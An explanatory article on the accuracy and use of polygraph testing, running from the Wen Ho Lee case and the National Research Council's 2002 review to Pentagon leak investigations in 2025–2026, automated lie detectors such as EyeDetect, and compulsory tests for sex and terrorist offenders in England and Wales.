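Prosecutors never charged Lee with espionage. They indicted him on 59 counts of mishandling nuclear weapons information, held him for nine months, and accepted a guilty plea to one count. Democracy Now! reported that the judge said the government's handling of the case had "embarrassed this entire nation." It has not been established whether all of Lee's answers in December 1998 were true, so no one can say which examiners scored him correctly.

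The polygraph sessions did help the investigators. Lee apparently made admissions in the interview after the February test, and these led to searches of his office and computer files. The investigation then turned to his copying of files from secure computers to insecure ones. Investigators learned of this real security violation from Lee's statements and the searches, and the polygraph charts alone would not have revealed it.

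### Aldrich Ames

Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, did great damage by selling secrets to Moscow from 1985 until his arrest in 1994. He passed the agency's routine polygraph tests in 1986 and 1991. Both results were clearly false negatives, because he later pleaded guilty to the spying. One case can't show how often spies pass, and the public seldom hears about spies whom a test has caught or discouraged.

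### The National Research Council's study

In November 2000 the department asked the National Academy of Sciences to review the research on the polygraph, particularly for screening staff. The academy's research arm, the National Research Council, set up a committee, chaired by the statistician Stephen Fienberg, to carry out the review, compare the polygraph with other techniques and suggest further research. The committee asked government agencies for classified research on countermeasures but received none. It released its findings in October 2002.

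The National Research Council's committee found 57 studies good enough to use for estimating accuracy, 50 from laboratories and seven from real investigations. Most of the relevant research fell below the standard American science agencies normally require to fund a study. The laboratory studies provided 52 sets of results from 3,099 examinations, with a median accuracy index of 0.86. The seven field studies, covering 582 examinations, had a median of 0.89, but a difference that small could easily be due to chance.

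At cut-offs that failed about 10 percent of truthful people, the share of liars caught ranged from 43 to 100 percent across studies. The committee found no explanation for this variation in the studies' size, quality or funding. Newer studies did not report better accuracy than older ones.

### Why real accuracy is probably lower

The committee thought that these figures overstated the polygraph's accuracy in practice, even for tests about specific incidents. It based this partly on the history of medical tests, which seldom work as well in ordinary clinics as in the studies that introduce them. Researchers developing a medical test usually try it on clear cases, with fresh materials and expert staff. Doctors then use it on patients who have milder disease or other illnesses, or who take medicines that interfere with the test. Polygraph researchers similarly use well-maintained equipment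 and skilled examiners, and they test people soon after an unambiguous mock crime.

Confessions bias the field studies. Examiners also often know the evidence before the test, so the charts' apparent accuracy may come partly from the police file.

The committee was not persuaded by the examiners' argument that high stakes make people easier to read, but said it could not determine the size of the overestimate.

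### Why criminal cases are a poor guide to screening

Applying these results to laboratory staff is harder still. All 57 studies concerned specific incidents. In four of them, including a validation study of the department's own test, researchers simulated screening by having volunteers commit a mock offence and then asking general questions. Accuracy in these four was similar to that in the other laboratory studies, but the volunteers who lied were hiding one recent act that they remembered clearly. The committee found only one field study of real screening, which was flawed and had results consistent with lower accuracy.

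The committee gave three reasons for not applying the results to screening. The first is that broad screening questions resemble comparison questions.

People may also not know whether their own answers are true. Suppose an engineer once left a classified computer without a secure screen saver while she went to the bathroom. If an examiner asks whether she has ever mishandled classified information, she has to decide whether this counts. A colleague who did the same thing may never think of it, so the two could give the same answer but produce very different charts. The agencies had no agreed standard for which answer was correct, and only some counted admissions of minor lapses as successes.

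Finally, guilt is far rarer among the people screened. About half of the people tested in criminal studies are usually guilty, while the share of spies among weapons scientists is presumably below one in 1,000. The lower rate means that a larger share of failed tests are wrong. It may also change how examiners behave, because they expect nearly everyone to be innocent.

Testing job applicants adds another difficulty, because the employer wants to predict how they will behave. An examiner may detect a lie about past drug use, but the committee found no tested theory linking such a lie to later spying.

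### Ten spies among 10,000 staff

The National Research Council illustrated the problem with an imaginary workforce of 10,000 people, 10 of them spies. It assumed an accuracy index of 0.90, which it considered higher than a real screening test could achieve. Examiners can choose either a cut-off that catches most of the spies or one that few loyal employees fail.

| | Strict cut-off | Lenient cut-off |
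|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail | 8 | 2 |
| Loyal staff who fail | 1,598 | 39 |
| Spies who pass | 2 | 8 |
| Loyal staff who pass | 8,392 | 9,951 |
| Chance that a person who failed is a spy | 1 in 201 | About 1 in 20 |
| Chance that a person who passed is a spy | 1 in 4,197 | 1 in 1,245 |

With the strict cut-off, 1,606 people fail, and investigators have to find the eight spies among them. Hundreds of careers will stall unless investigators can clear people quickly. With the lenient cut-off, only 41 people fail, which is a manageable number to investigate, but eight of the ten spies keep their access to secrets.

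More than 99.5 percent of the verdicts are correct with the lenient cut-off, but an examiner who passed everybody without testing them would be right 99.9 percent of the time. A pass only slightly lowers the chance that a given employee is a spy, from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,245.

A less accurate test makes both choices worse. Under the bell-curve assumption, a test with an accuracy index of 0.80 would fail about 3,600 loyal staff if its cut-off were set to catch eight spies. A cut-off that failed only 39 loyal staff would catch fewer than one spy on average.

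Agencies appeared to have chosen lenient cut-offs. The Defense Department reported that about 3 percent of the people it had tested, 290 of 8,784, had reacted significantly or disclosed something of substance. If about 3 percent of loyal staff fail, a test with an accuracy index of 0.90 would catch roughly half of the spies, and one with an index of 0.80 about a quarter. After the arrest of Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who had spied for Moscow, the FBI tested 700 staff, and its director said in April 2002 that fewer than 1 percent had unresolved results. The National Research Council thought that even three such tests during Hanssen's 15 years of spying would probably not have exposed him before he did considerable damage.

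The committee concluded that the department faced "an unacceptable choice" between accusing too many loyal employees and missing too many serious threats. It said the polygraph was not accurate enough for federal agencies to rely on it to screen employees.

### Deterrence, admissions and overconfidence

The committee thought polygraph screening probably discouraged some people from breaking security rules or applying for sensitive jobs, led others to admit violations, and increased public confidence. It believed these benefits came from people's faith in the machine rather than from its accuracy.

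The evidence for these benefits was thin. Many anecdotes described admissions, but no scientific study had directly measured how useful the tests were. The committee was struck by how little anyone knew about deterrence, but it expected random testing to deter people better than tests at fixed intervals, which a spy can prepare for.

A screening programme that depends on employees believing that the polygraph works is hard to sustain. A lenient cut-off protects loyal staff, but employees have less to fear if they learn that almost nobody fails. Over time, evidence that the test is inaccurate will also weaken its effect on those who read the research, and nuclear scientists are more likely than most to read it.

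The National Research Council warned that security officials can also become overconfident in the polygraph and relax other precautions once staff have passed. Its members had met officials in several agencies and found a widespread belief that passing "cleared" a person of suspicion. A programme's deterrent effect depends on staff believing in the polygraph, but security officials must not share that belief, even though they often take the same tests.

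The committee also warned about the harm of false accusations. At one point the CIA had several hundred unresolved polygraph cases, and some of its officers were in effect suspended for years. Skilled people might leave, or never apply, to avoid that risk. Some evidence suggested that truthful people may react to the test like liars if others believe they are guilty or if they belong to a stigmatised group.

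### The agencies' reply

Frank Horvath, a criminal justice professor at Michigan State University, responded to critics in CBS News' *Not Close Enough For Government Work* that "there is no alternative right now." The committee agreed that no other technique had outperformed the polygraph, but that doesn't make screening worthwhile, since an agency could instead spend the money on closer checks of finances and travel, or on making secrets harder to copy.

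The government's fullest defence was based on admissions. In the Department of Energy's *Counterintelligence Evaluation Regulations* (2005), officials wrote that agencies using the polygraph had caught job applicants sent by foreign governments. They added that employees had admitted during tests to:

- knowingly giving classified information to foreign intelligence services
- concealing contacts with foreign intelligence officers
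- trying to make secret contact with foreign embassies
- planning or seriously considering espionage

According to the department, agencies had used these admissions to end some secret relationships with foreign officers and prevent others. If so, the benefit was substantial, since a single spy in a weapons laboratory could do enormous harm. But the department did not say how many people agencies had tested to get these admissions, how many had confessed before the polygraph recording began, or how many would have confessed to a skilled interviewer without a polygraph. Officials had seen classified summaries from other agencies, which outsiders could not check.

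The department also argued that the committee had objected only to using the polygraph as the sole basis for decisions. It compared a failed test to an anonymous tip, which investigators check before acting on it. The committee had said that if agencies screened at all, a failed test should only trigger further investigation, but its main conclusion was broader than the department suggested. The committee also noted that doctors who screen for rare diseases usually have a more accurate second test for patients who test positive on the first, and that no such test exists for spying.

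The comparison with tips is more convincing with a lenient cut-off, which would give investigators about 40 leads. A strict cut-off would give them about 1,600, nearly all of them false and involving people whom nobody had any other reason to suspect. Checking leads also doesn't catch spies who pass the test. The department accepted that false negatives were certain in a workforce where "virtually everyone is an honest patriot," but replied that background checks also miss spies, so agencies need several safeguards. That is a reasonable defence of using an imperfect tool, provided officials don't treat a pass as proof of loyalty.

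### From universal screening to the 2006 rule

Congress had told the department to write new polygraph rules that took the study into account. In April 2003, six months after the committee released its findings, Energy Secretary Spencer Abraham proposed keeping the existing programme. The Department of Energy's *DOE Issues Notice Of Proposed Rulemaking On Polygraph Use* (2003) cited the national security environment, the fighting in Iraq and the war on terrorism. Most public comments were critical. Managers at the weapons laboratories worried about morale and recruitment, and Senator Pete Domenici of New Mexico, where Los Alamos is located, asked the department to reconsider.

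In September 2003 the Energy Department's deputy secretary, Kyle McSlarrow, told the Senate that he had recommended cutting the number of people subject to compulsory tests from potentially more than 20,000 to about 4,500. In January 2005 the department issued a formal proposal that followed his plan and added random tests. Testing fewer people would have reduced the total number of false positives, but not the risk of one for each loyal person still tested, because that risk depends on the test's accuracy and cut-off.

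The final rule, in the Department of Energy's *Counterintelligence Evaluation Regulations* (2006), took effect on 30 October 2006 and ended general screening without specific cause. People in high-risk jobs still had a counterintelligence review when they applied and every five years, but this was now mainly a check of their files. The department would require a polygraph test only if:

- the review raised concerns about foreign connections that warranted a test
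- the person's work involved another agency's activities and that agency required a test
- another agency asked for a test before accepting the person on assignment
- the department selected the person at random for a review
- the department was investigating a specific incident

The department also kept its ban on punishing people or denying them access to secrets solely because of a polygraph result. It expected to test 2,000 to 2,500 people in 2006 and 2007. Opponents wanted it to stop using polygraphs entirely, but it replied that Congress had ordered a new polygraph programme and so intended polygraphs to be used.

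The random tests are still screening, because the department has no reason to suspect the people it selects. Their justification is deterrence, which the committee thought likely but found little evidence for.

### The agencies that carried on

The department's rule did not bind the rest of the government. The National Research Council had listed the CIA, the National Security Agency, the Defense Intelligence Agency, the FBI, the Secret Service and others as agencies that used polygraphs for screening. FBI applicants, for example, had to pass a polygraph test before they could be hired. A false positive can end an employee's career and deprive the agency of someone it has trained. An agency loses less when it rejects an applicant, so it can more easily tolerate errors that harm applicants.

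Six people challenged polygraph screening in court after the FBI and the Secret Service turned them down following failed tests. A federal judge rejected their case on 2 October 2006, three days after the Energy Department published its rule, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Energy Dept Will Significantly Reduce Polygraph Testing*. In 2008 the Pentagon increased its counterintelligence screening and hired contractors to conduct some of the tests. Official inspectors were still reviewing the polygraph programmes at the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs American spy satellites, in 2014 and at the FBI in 2018. In 2025 agencies again used polygraphs to search for leakers.

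## Polygraphs and the Pentagon's search for leakers, 2025–2026

Since early 2025, the Defense Department, the Department of Homeland Security and the FBI have all used polygraph tests to look for employees who leaked to reporters. Investigators often start with a known leak and a short list of possible sources, and polygraphs are better suited to this than to screening thousands of scientists for spies. But none of the publicly described Pentagon tests has identified a leaker.

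### The first tests, spring 2025

In March 2025 a news report revealed that the Pentagon was preparing to brief Tesla chief executive Elon Musk about China. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted to know who had leaked the plan. According to Mediaite's *Leakers Tell New York Times the Pentagon Administered Polygraph Tests*, he shouted at Admiral Christopher Grady, then acting chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and threatened to hook him up to a polygraph. Grady did not take a test at the time.

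On 21 March Joe Kasper, Hegseth's chief of staff, announced an investigation into unauthorised disclosures and said it could include polygraph tests. The tests began in April. Lamothe and Nakashima report in *Hegseth team told to stop polygraph tests after complaint to White House* that Hegseth approved them and that his private lawyer, Tim Parlatore, who also worked part-time as a military aide, advised on them. Examiners tested members of a team that dealt with drug cartels and border security. They also tested Colonel Ricky Buria, an aide whose result was inconclusive and whom Hegseth later made a senior adviser. Hegseth also threatened to test Lieutenant General Douglas Sims, the director of the Joint Staff. He later decided not to promote Sims, although General Dan Caine, the new chairman of the Joint Chiefs, had intervened on Sims's behalf.

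Also in April, Hegseth fired three senior appointees and accused them of leaking. They denied it, and his team presented no evidence. John Ullyot, a former Pentagon spokesman, said none of the three had taken a polygraph test beforehand.

The tests stopped after Patrick Weaver, another of Hegseth's advisers, complained to the White House that he might have to take one. Someone close to the administration then called and gave the instruction to end them.

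That April, the FBI confirmed it was using the polygraph to find employees who had talked to the press. Homeland Security's spokeswoman, Tricia McLaughlin, told NPR, "We can, should, and will polygraph personnel," and said the department would prosecute suspected leakers. The NPR report, as carried by Michigan Public, did not include the number of people either agency had tested.

### The draft plan for random tests

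By October 2025 the Pentagon had drafted a much larger programme. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Pentagon plans widespread random polygraphs, NDAs to stanch leaks* (2025) describes two documents from Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg. One would make everyone in the defense secretary's office and the Joint Staff, more than 5,000 people, sign an agreement not to release non-public information without approval. The other would subject them to random polygraph tests. The documents set no limit by rank, so anyone from an administrative assistant to a four-star general could be tested.

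The Defense Department already used the polygraph heavily. The Federation of American Scientists reported that the department gave more than 43,000 tests in one year around 2010, mostly to screen applicants and staff. But headquarters staff with access to classified information did not have to take random tests.

Feinberg wrote that protecting sensitive information was essential to national security and the safety of troops. Mark Zaid, a lawyer who has represented whistleblowers, thought the plan had more to do with loyalty to the leadership than with foreign spies. A former senior defense official saw "some goodness" in it but called the measures scare tactics against people who talk to the press. Both critics have a point about the agreement. Federal law already makes it a crime to leak classified information, and other rules cover sensitive unclassified information, so the agreement would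 mainly add a ban on releasing everything else.

The documents were unsigned and undated, and the Pentagon's chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, called the report "untrue and irresponsible." Alan Saquella, a certified polygraph examiner, considers the polygraph useful in investigations but told NPR that testing people at random wastes resources and hurts morale. *Pentagon Plans Random Polygraphs for Leakers*, a post on the campaign site AntiPolygraph.org, points out that random tests can deter people only if they know they might have to take one.

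### The Joint Staff tests, summer 2026

In 2026, during the war with Iran, news organisations reported that the United States was running short of long-range missiles and Patriot interceptors. President Trump denied the shortage, called the disclosures treasonous and promised that investigators would hunt down those responsible. The New York Times reported on 4 September that investigators had given polygraph tests in August to about 50 military officers and civilians on the Joint Staff. The investigators asked whether they had given journalists information about the shortage (Loving, 2026, *Pentagon Puts Roughly 50 Joint Staff Members Through Polygraph Tests*).

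The same day, CBS News' *Top military officials faced polygraphs over leaks of sensitive information* put the number tested at several dozen, including officials from Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, and other senior commanders. Officials told CBS that such tests were often routine for people at this level but testing so many at once was extremely rare. Two sources said nobody had failed the questions about leaking to the media.

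The Express Tribune's *High-ranking US military officials subjected to polygraph tests over information leaks* (2026) adds that the military used its own investigators rather than the FBI and did not test Caine. Very few people had access to the munitions figures, so officials also worried that a foreign spy might be among them. The session therefore combined a specific-incident test about the missile figures with a screening test for spying.

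### What a test can show about a known leak

Investigators can narrow the list of suspects by finding out who had access to the leaked information. The table compares a pool of 50 people, one of whom leaked a secret, with random testing of 5,000 staff, 10 of whom have leaked something. The error rates are estimates by Honts and colleagues, and the numbers of leakers are assumptions.

| | 50 people who knew one secret | 5,000 headquarters staff |
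|---|---|---|
| Leakers | 1 | 10 |
| Leakers who fail, on average | 0.9 | 9 |
| Innocent people who fail, on average | 8 | 783 |
| Chance that a person who failed is a leaker | About 1 in 10 | About 1 in 90 |

Investigators could check the phone records and calendars of nine people in a few days, but not those of almost 800. The table also makes random testing look more accurate than it is, because its error rates come from tests about specific incidents. The question "Have you ever released non-public information without approval?" is as open to interpretation as the weapons laboratories' screening questions, since senior officials routinely talk to outsiders and may disagree about what it covers.

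JASON, a group of scientists who advise the Defense Department, drew the same distinction in 2008. It found that the polygraph could tell lies from truth "at rates well above chance" in questions about a specific incident but was not useful for screening. The department refused to release the report in 2010 and relented only after a decade-long appeal (Aftergood, *Quest for Truth*, 2021).

The result CBS reported does not fit these error rates. If 16 percent of truthful people fail, the chance that 50 innocent people would all pass is about 1 in 5,000. The examiners must have used a much more lenient cut-off, or questioned people who reacted further and then cleared them. A cut-off that failed only 3 percent of truthful people would miss a leaker about half the time, even at an accuracy index of 0.90. Investigators who were 80 percent sure beforehand that the leaker was among the 50 should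 still be about 69 percent sure after everyone passed such a test.

The source may also have been outside the pool. If an official shared figures with an aide or a member of Congress who then talked to a reporter, the official could truthfully deny having told any journalist.

A concealed information test would not help, although it can work well with a small group of suspects. Everyone in the pool would recognise the leaked figures. Among the suspects, only the leaker would know details such as where the conversation took place, and investigators could usually learn those only from the reporter.

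### Earlier leak hunts

The closest precedent dates from January 1982, when the Pentagon gave lie-detector tests to about 25 senior officials. The press had learned of a Pentagon meeting at which an official said that rearmament could cost $750 billion more than planned. Deputy Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci, a former deputy director of the CIA, took the first test, and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs also took one. Halloran (1982), in *25 TAKE LIE TESTS AS PENTAGON SEEKS DISCLOSURE SOURCE*, reported that the tests had not identified the leaker and that officials had little hope of finding the source.

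In 1999 the Pentagon said it was expanding the use of polygraphs on staff who had access to leaked classified information, according to the Daily Herald. George Maschke, a former Army interrogator and reserve intelligence officer who founded AntiPolygraph.org, told the paper that officials have used the tests on and off since the 1990s to scare sources out of talking to reporters. Maschke has a personal stake, since he failed a polygraph when he applied to the FBI.

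AntiPolygraph.org says there is no documented case of a polygraph solving a federal leak investigation. This is hard to check, because agencies can deal with leakers quietly. The closest counter-example is probably the CIA's dismissal of an officer, Mary McCarthy, in 2006. Officials said she had admitted unauthorised contacts with reporters after a polygraph test, but her lawyer denied that she had leaked classified information. Even by the officials' account, her admission settled the matter, and nobody outside the agency can tell whether the polygraph charts contributed.

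Brian O'Neill, who spent 27 years at the CIA, argues in O'Neill (2026), *The Pentagon is using polygraphs to hunt leakers*, that the tests are more theatre than fact and can convey false certainty. An earlier article in Defense One (2025) attributed the "theater" verdict to the National Academy of Sciences. That overstates the criticism in the Academy's 2003 report, which found that tests about specific incidents did better than chance. O'Neill's concern about false certainty is better founded, because officials who treat 50 passes as proof that the Joint Staff has no leakers may stop looking there.

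It is also uncertain whether the tests deter leaks. Within weeks of the 2026 tests, several officials described them anonymously to CBS News, while the president was threatening leakers with prison. The officials may have revealed nothing classified, but the tests did not stop them from talking to the press.

### EyeDetect

The Defense Department has been looking for something better than the polygraph for years. One candidate is EyeDetect, made by Converus, a Utah company, one of whose employees co-wrote the 2021 defence of the polygraph. The person answers questions on a computer screen while a high-speed infrared camera tracks changes in pupil size and eye movement. An algorithm converts these measurements into a credibility score, with no examiner to interpret them.

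Converus assumes that lying takes more mental effort than telling the truth and that this effort shows in the eyes. The theory avoids the polygraph's dependence on fear, which is an advantage. But Ewout Meijer, a psychologist at Maastricht University, told The Intercept that lying does not always take more effort. Someone asked what they did exactly a year ago might find it easier to invent an answer than to remember. The psychologist Leonard Saxe argued that the software may also classify frightened people as liars when they are trying hard to answer correctly.

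WIRED's *An Eye Scanning Lie Detector Is Forging a Dystopian Future* reported that Converus claimed 86 percent accuracy for its eye-scanning lie detector. If that rate applied equally to liars and truthful people, and 50 of 1,000 job applicants were lying, 43 liars and 133 truthful applicants would fail. Converus says EyeDetect+, an upgraded version that adds polygraph-style measurements such as heart rate, is 90 percent accurate.

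Much of the evidence comes from people connected with Converus. Its chief scientist, John Kircher, is a former consultant to the CIA and the Defense Department. Russ Warner, who spoke for the company, said that a study of more than 300 people found no significant difference between eye measurements in the laboratory and in the field. However, a member of Converus's advisory board said in 2020 that the data were limited, came mostly from one laboratory, and needed replication by others before he would use the system in the field.

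Government trials could have supplied that replication. The National Center for Credibility Assessment, which oversees the Defense Department's lie-detection research, ran the main ones, and Biometric Update's *Eye-movement deception detection studied as part of Pentagon's vetting modernization* traces them through budget documents:

- By 2022 the Defense Intelligence Agency was testing EyeDetect on personnel in specialised training, with "mixed results."
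- The center then commissioned Oak Ridge National Laboratory to write a government-owned algorithm for scoring the measurements.
- Congress added $3 million for the work in the 2023 budget.
- The University of Maryland and Texas A&M University later ran field trials on questions relevant to the Texas–Mexico border.

These documents give no accuracy figures, so the public cannot tell whether "mixed" means the eye measurements were uninformative or the company scored them poorly. The decision to write a new algorithm would make more sense if the scoring was the problem. The 2026 budget documents still mentioned collecting EyeDetect data but listed no new money for it.

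Warner said that directives from the Defense Department and the director of national intelligence allow only the polygraph for lie detection, and that Converus was lobbying to change them. The State Department nevertheless paid the company $25,000 to vet local staff for its embassy in Guatemala with EyeDetect.

### Polygraph+

The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which vets people for security clearances, wants to rebuild the polygraph. Its 2027 budget request seeks $30.3 million over five years for a programme called Polygraph+ or Polygraph Next, according to Stanciuc's *Pentagon seeks $30.3m for an AI lie detector to vet its staff* (2026). The first year would cost $6.42 million. Congress had not approved the request by late September 2026.

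The programme has two main parts. The first is automated scoring, including machine learning, in which software learns from past examinations which patterns go with lying. The second is "standoff sensing," or measuring the body without attaching anything to it. In 2023 the Pentagon chose two companies to build prototypes. Presage Technologies says it can measure heart rate and breathing with ordinary cameras, and Altec Research's device tracks head movement, facial skin temperature and pore activity.

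Automated scoring could end disputes like the one over Wen Ho Lee, whose charts some reviewers read as truthful and others as deceptive, but it would not make the results correct. Software trained on real cases confirmed by confessions would inherit the bias in those records, and software trained on mock crimes would rely on data from volunteers with little to lose.

At best, contactless sensors would record the same ambiguous bodily reactions from a distance. JASON's 2008 report reviewed radar, thermal imaging, eye tracking and a laser method of measuring heartbeat, and found none of them mature. The sensors may have improved since then, but better ones would also allow testing people without their knowledge, which is impossible with a polygraph's cuff and finger electrodes.

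In a statement published on 5 October 2026, DCSA told Defense News that its "Modernizing Polygraph" research did not include generative AI, large language models, the coding of facial expressions, or analysis of "micro-expressions" or the voice (Sternstein, 2026, *Has the Pentagon given up on AI polygraph analysis of trustworthiness?*). The agency said it would keep monitoring such technologies for possible later use.

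Declassified slides had shown that researchers were also developing AI models to scan spoken and written language for "deceptive speech," but the agency did not address those models. Its denial covered only active research in one programme, so it does not show whether other parts of the department use the methods it ruled out. The agency also did not rule out the machine-learning scoring and contactless sensing in its budget request.

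### Refusing a test

Federal employees have little protection if they refuse a polygraph. The Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988, which lets most private employees refuse, exempts government employers, so the consequences of refusing depend mainly on the agency's rules and the job. Dan Meyer, a lawyer who handles security clearances, says in Federal News Network's *Why agencies still use polygraphs and what a recent failure means* (2026) that the sensitivity of a position determines whether its holder must take a test. An employee who refuses can lose access to classified information, and with it a job that requires such access. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court held that the board hearing federal employees' appeals could not review the merits of a clearance denial.

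The right against self-incrimination still applies, and it matters here because leaking classified information is a crime. Evidence that the accused refused a polygraph test is also inadmissible at a court-martial. Both protections are strongest in a criminal trial, but most people in a leak investigation have more reason to fear damage to their careers than prosecution.

In 1983, President Reagan directed agencies to change their rules so that they could require staff with access to classified information to take polygraph tests in leak investigations. The government quietly modified the polygraph provisions the following year and never put them into effect, according to FAS's *New DNI Guidance on Polygraph Testing Against Leaks*. Formal rules may matter less than pressure, since no one declined in 1982 when Carlucci only asked for volunteers.

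Meyer thinks the polygraph is weak evidence but opposes exceptions for particular people. Recent events show why exceptions are a problem. In the Homeland Security case he was discussing, the acting head of the department's cyber defence agency reportedly did not pass a test, and employees were then accused of wrongly making him take it. At the Pentagon, Weaver avoided a test by complaining to the White House, an option few of his colleagues had.

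## Compulsory polygraph tests for released offenders in England and Wales

Many prisoners in England and Wales serve the last part of their sentence in the community "on licence", supervised by a probation officer and subject to a set of conditions. Since 2014 the conditions for high-risk sex offenders have included regular polygraph tests, and an offender who refuses one can go back to prison. The Probation Service had carried out more than 9,000 tests by June 2025, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Crime and Policing Bill Overview IA* (2025), an official assessment of the costs of extending the scheme.

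### The law and its extensions

The scheme goes back to several cases in which sex offenders on licence attacked and killed children. The Offender Management Act 2007 lets the justice secretary add a polygraph condition to the licence of an adult serving 12 months or more for a sexual offence. The legal purposes of the tests are to monitor whether the offender is obeying the other licence conditions and to improve how staff manage the offender.

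| Who must take tests | Since | Evidence officials had beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Sex offenders in the East and West Midlands | April 2009 | Two trials with volunteers |
| Sex offenders across England and Wales | January 2014 | The Midlands pilot |
| Terrorist offenders | June 2021 | The Midlands pilot; nobody tried the tests on terrorists first |
| High-risk domestic abusers in some areas | July 2021 | None on this group in Britain; this is itself a pilot |
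| Murderers judged likely to commit a sexual offence, and some others | June 2026 | The Midlands pilot and a review of the terrorism tests |

The government extended compulsory testing to terrorist offenders after attacks at Fishmongers' Hall and in Streatham, both by men recently released from prison. Keeton, Gerasimov and Pearce (2023) reviewed the first two years for the Ministry of Justice in *The use and operation of counter-terrorism polygraph examinations* and judged the tests effective for managing risk. They looked at how the process worked and what the people involved thought of it, so the review cannot show whether the tests prevented any crime.

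The latest extension, in the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, took effect on 29 June 2026. It covers murderers, people whose sentence for a sexual offence ends while they are still serving another sentence, and people whose older crimes had a link to terrorism that courts could not formally record at the time. The ministry's best estimate was 175 more offenders a year in the sexual-risk groups, each taking three tests, or about 525 extra tests a year. The average since 2014 had been roughly 800 tests a year. The ministry estimated the cost at £6.5 million over ten years but did not put a monetary value on the benefits because it lacked the evidence.

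### One man's test

Suppose Paul leaves prison on licence partway through a five-year sentence for sexually assaulting a child. His licence bars him from being alone with children and from going near his victim's home. *Polygraph Examinations* (2026), issued by HM Prison and Probation Service (HMPPS), requires his probation officer to request a polygraph condition if standard assessments rate him a high risk both of causing serious harm and of committing another sexual offence. If they rate him a high risk only of causing serious harm, the officer may still request the condition but must show why it is necessary.

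Paul's first test normally takes place 8 to 16 weeks after his release, so that he has had time to break the rules. Before the test, the examiner, a probation officer with polygraph training, asks Paul's own officer about any concerns and then writes the questions, such as "Since your release, have you been alone with a child?"

A polygraph session usually lasts two to three hours, but the sensors record for only a small part of it. The examiner first interviews the offender at length about their life, health and licence, and tells them the exact test questions. The offender then takes a practice test, followed by up to five short runs through the real one. Afterwards the examiner gives the offender the result and interviews them again, and the offender's own probation officer is supposed to join them.

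| What Paul does | What follows |
|---|---|
| Passes | Another test in about six months |
| Gives charts that the examiner cannot interpret | Another test within four weeks |
| Fails but admits nothing | Another test in about three months; his officer must consider further action |
| Refuses to cooperate, misses the test or uses countermeasures | A breach of his licence, for which his officer can seek his return to prison |
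| Admits breaking a condition | His officer must consider returning him to prison |
| Admits a new crime | His officer can tell the police, who may investigate |

A failed test alone cannot send Paul back to prison. That protection comes from official policy rather than the Act, so ministers could drop it without asking Parliament to change the law. The Act itself protects him through section 30, which bars prosecutors from using what he says in the session, or his physical reactions, in criminal proceedings against him.

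Returning someone to prison for breaking a licence is not a criminal prosecution, so section 30 does not apply. If Paul admits that he babysat his nephew, no jury can hear the admission, but he can still go back to prison for it. The Parole Board, which decides on the release of many recalled prisoners, may then ask for the polygraph report and question the examiner.

The examiner must record the whole session. Michael Crowe's case showed that such recordings are valuable when people dispute a confession. But the examiner normally has to delete the recording within a month of the test, and Paul is not allowed to make his own. If he later tells the Parole Board that the report misquotes him, the recording that could settle the question may already have been deleted.

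### What the Midlands pilot found

The main evidence for the scheme comes from *The evaluation of the mandatory polygraph pilot* (Gannon, Wood and colleagues, 2012), which compared 332 sex offenders in the Midlands, who had to take tests, with 303 in northern England, who did not. Between April 2010 and December 2011 the researchers telephoned the offenders' probation officers every three months to ask about "clinically significant disclosures", meaning new information from the offender that changed how staff supervised, treated or assessed him.

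| | Tested | Not tested |
|---|---|---|
| Offenders who made at least one such disclosure | 254 of 332 (77%) | 155 of 303 (51%) |
| Average disclosures per offender | 2.60 | 1.25 |
| Average time under supervision | 343 days | 272 days |
| Disclosures about current sexual behaviour | 131 | 22 |
| Disclosures about the past, such as unknown offences | 23 | 43 |

The tested group had more time to make disclosures. After a rough adjustment for this, they made 2.8 disclosures a year, compared with 1.7 in the comparison group, and the researchers' own adjustment also left a clear difference. The tested offenders revealed less about their past, probably because the questions were about whether they were keeping to their licence. The disclosures were about equally serious in both groups.

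Nearly all of the difference in disclosures between the two groups arose in the polygraph sessions. In ordinary supervision, the groups disclosed about the same amount. Offenders made an average of 1.49 disclosures each in polygraph sessions, 0.96 of them in the interview before the test.

The study has weaknesses that could have exaggerated the effect. The offenders were not randomly assigned to the two groups, although the groups were similar in age and criminal record. The probation officers knew which group they were in, and those in the Midlands may have felt that the researchers expected them to report a lot. Information counted as a disclosure only if the officer acted on it, so an officer who took polygraph sessions more seriously than routine meetings would have recorded more disclosures even if offenders had said the same things.

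Gannon and colleagues did not measure whether tested offenders committed fewer crimes or test the polygraph's accuracy, and nobody checked whether the disclosures were true.

The pilot's results allow a rough estimate of how many tests gave the wrong result. On their first test, 95 offenders failed and 168 passed, excluding unclear and incomplete tests. If the error rates that Honts and colleagues estimated for specific-incident tests applied here, about 30 of the 95 would have been telling the truth and about 9 of the 168 would have been lying. But the pilot used screening tests that covered months of an offender's life, so they were probably less accurate. A test with an accuracy index of 0.80, set to catch 70 percent of liars and fail 25 percent of truthful people, would produce the same number of failures, and about half of those who failed would have been telling the truth.

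The failure rate fell from 29 percent on the first test to 18 percent on the second, and the researchers suggested that offenders were beginning to cooperate better. They reported a further fall to 9.6 percent on the third test, but that figure appears to be a mistake, because 19 failures out of 84 is 23 percent. Later tests are also hard to compare with earlier ones because people who fail take their next test sooner, so they are overrepresented among those who reach a third test early.

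### Useful information from an unreliable machine

The best argument for the scheme is that a test can be useful even if the polygraph does not detect lies. Probation officers have to judge whether an offender is becoming more likely to reoffend, and they depend heavily on what he chooses to tell them. In the pilot, the prospect of a test led offenders to disclose more, mostly before the sensors had recorded anything. Officers used the information to tighten supervision, warn offenders or alert other agencies. The Home Office's *Mandatory polygraph tests factsheet* quotes a police view that information from tests had led to the protection of children in a significant number of cases.

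Mistakes do less harm in these tests than in a murder investigation or a job application. A released offender is already under supervision, and if he fails a test while telling the truth, he is usually retested sooner and questioned more closely. He may find that unfair and frightening, but it harms him much less than a conviction would.

*Testing and Evaluation of the Use of Polygraphs* (2008), an American study of high-risk domestic violence probationers, found that the drug use, gun possession and further violence revealed in polygraph sessions predicted later arrests. This supports using disclosures to decide whom to watch, but it does not show that watching them prevented any crimes.

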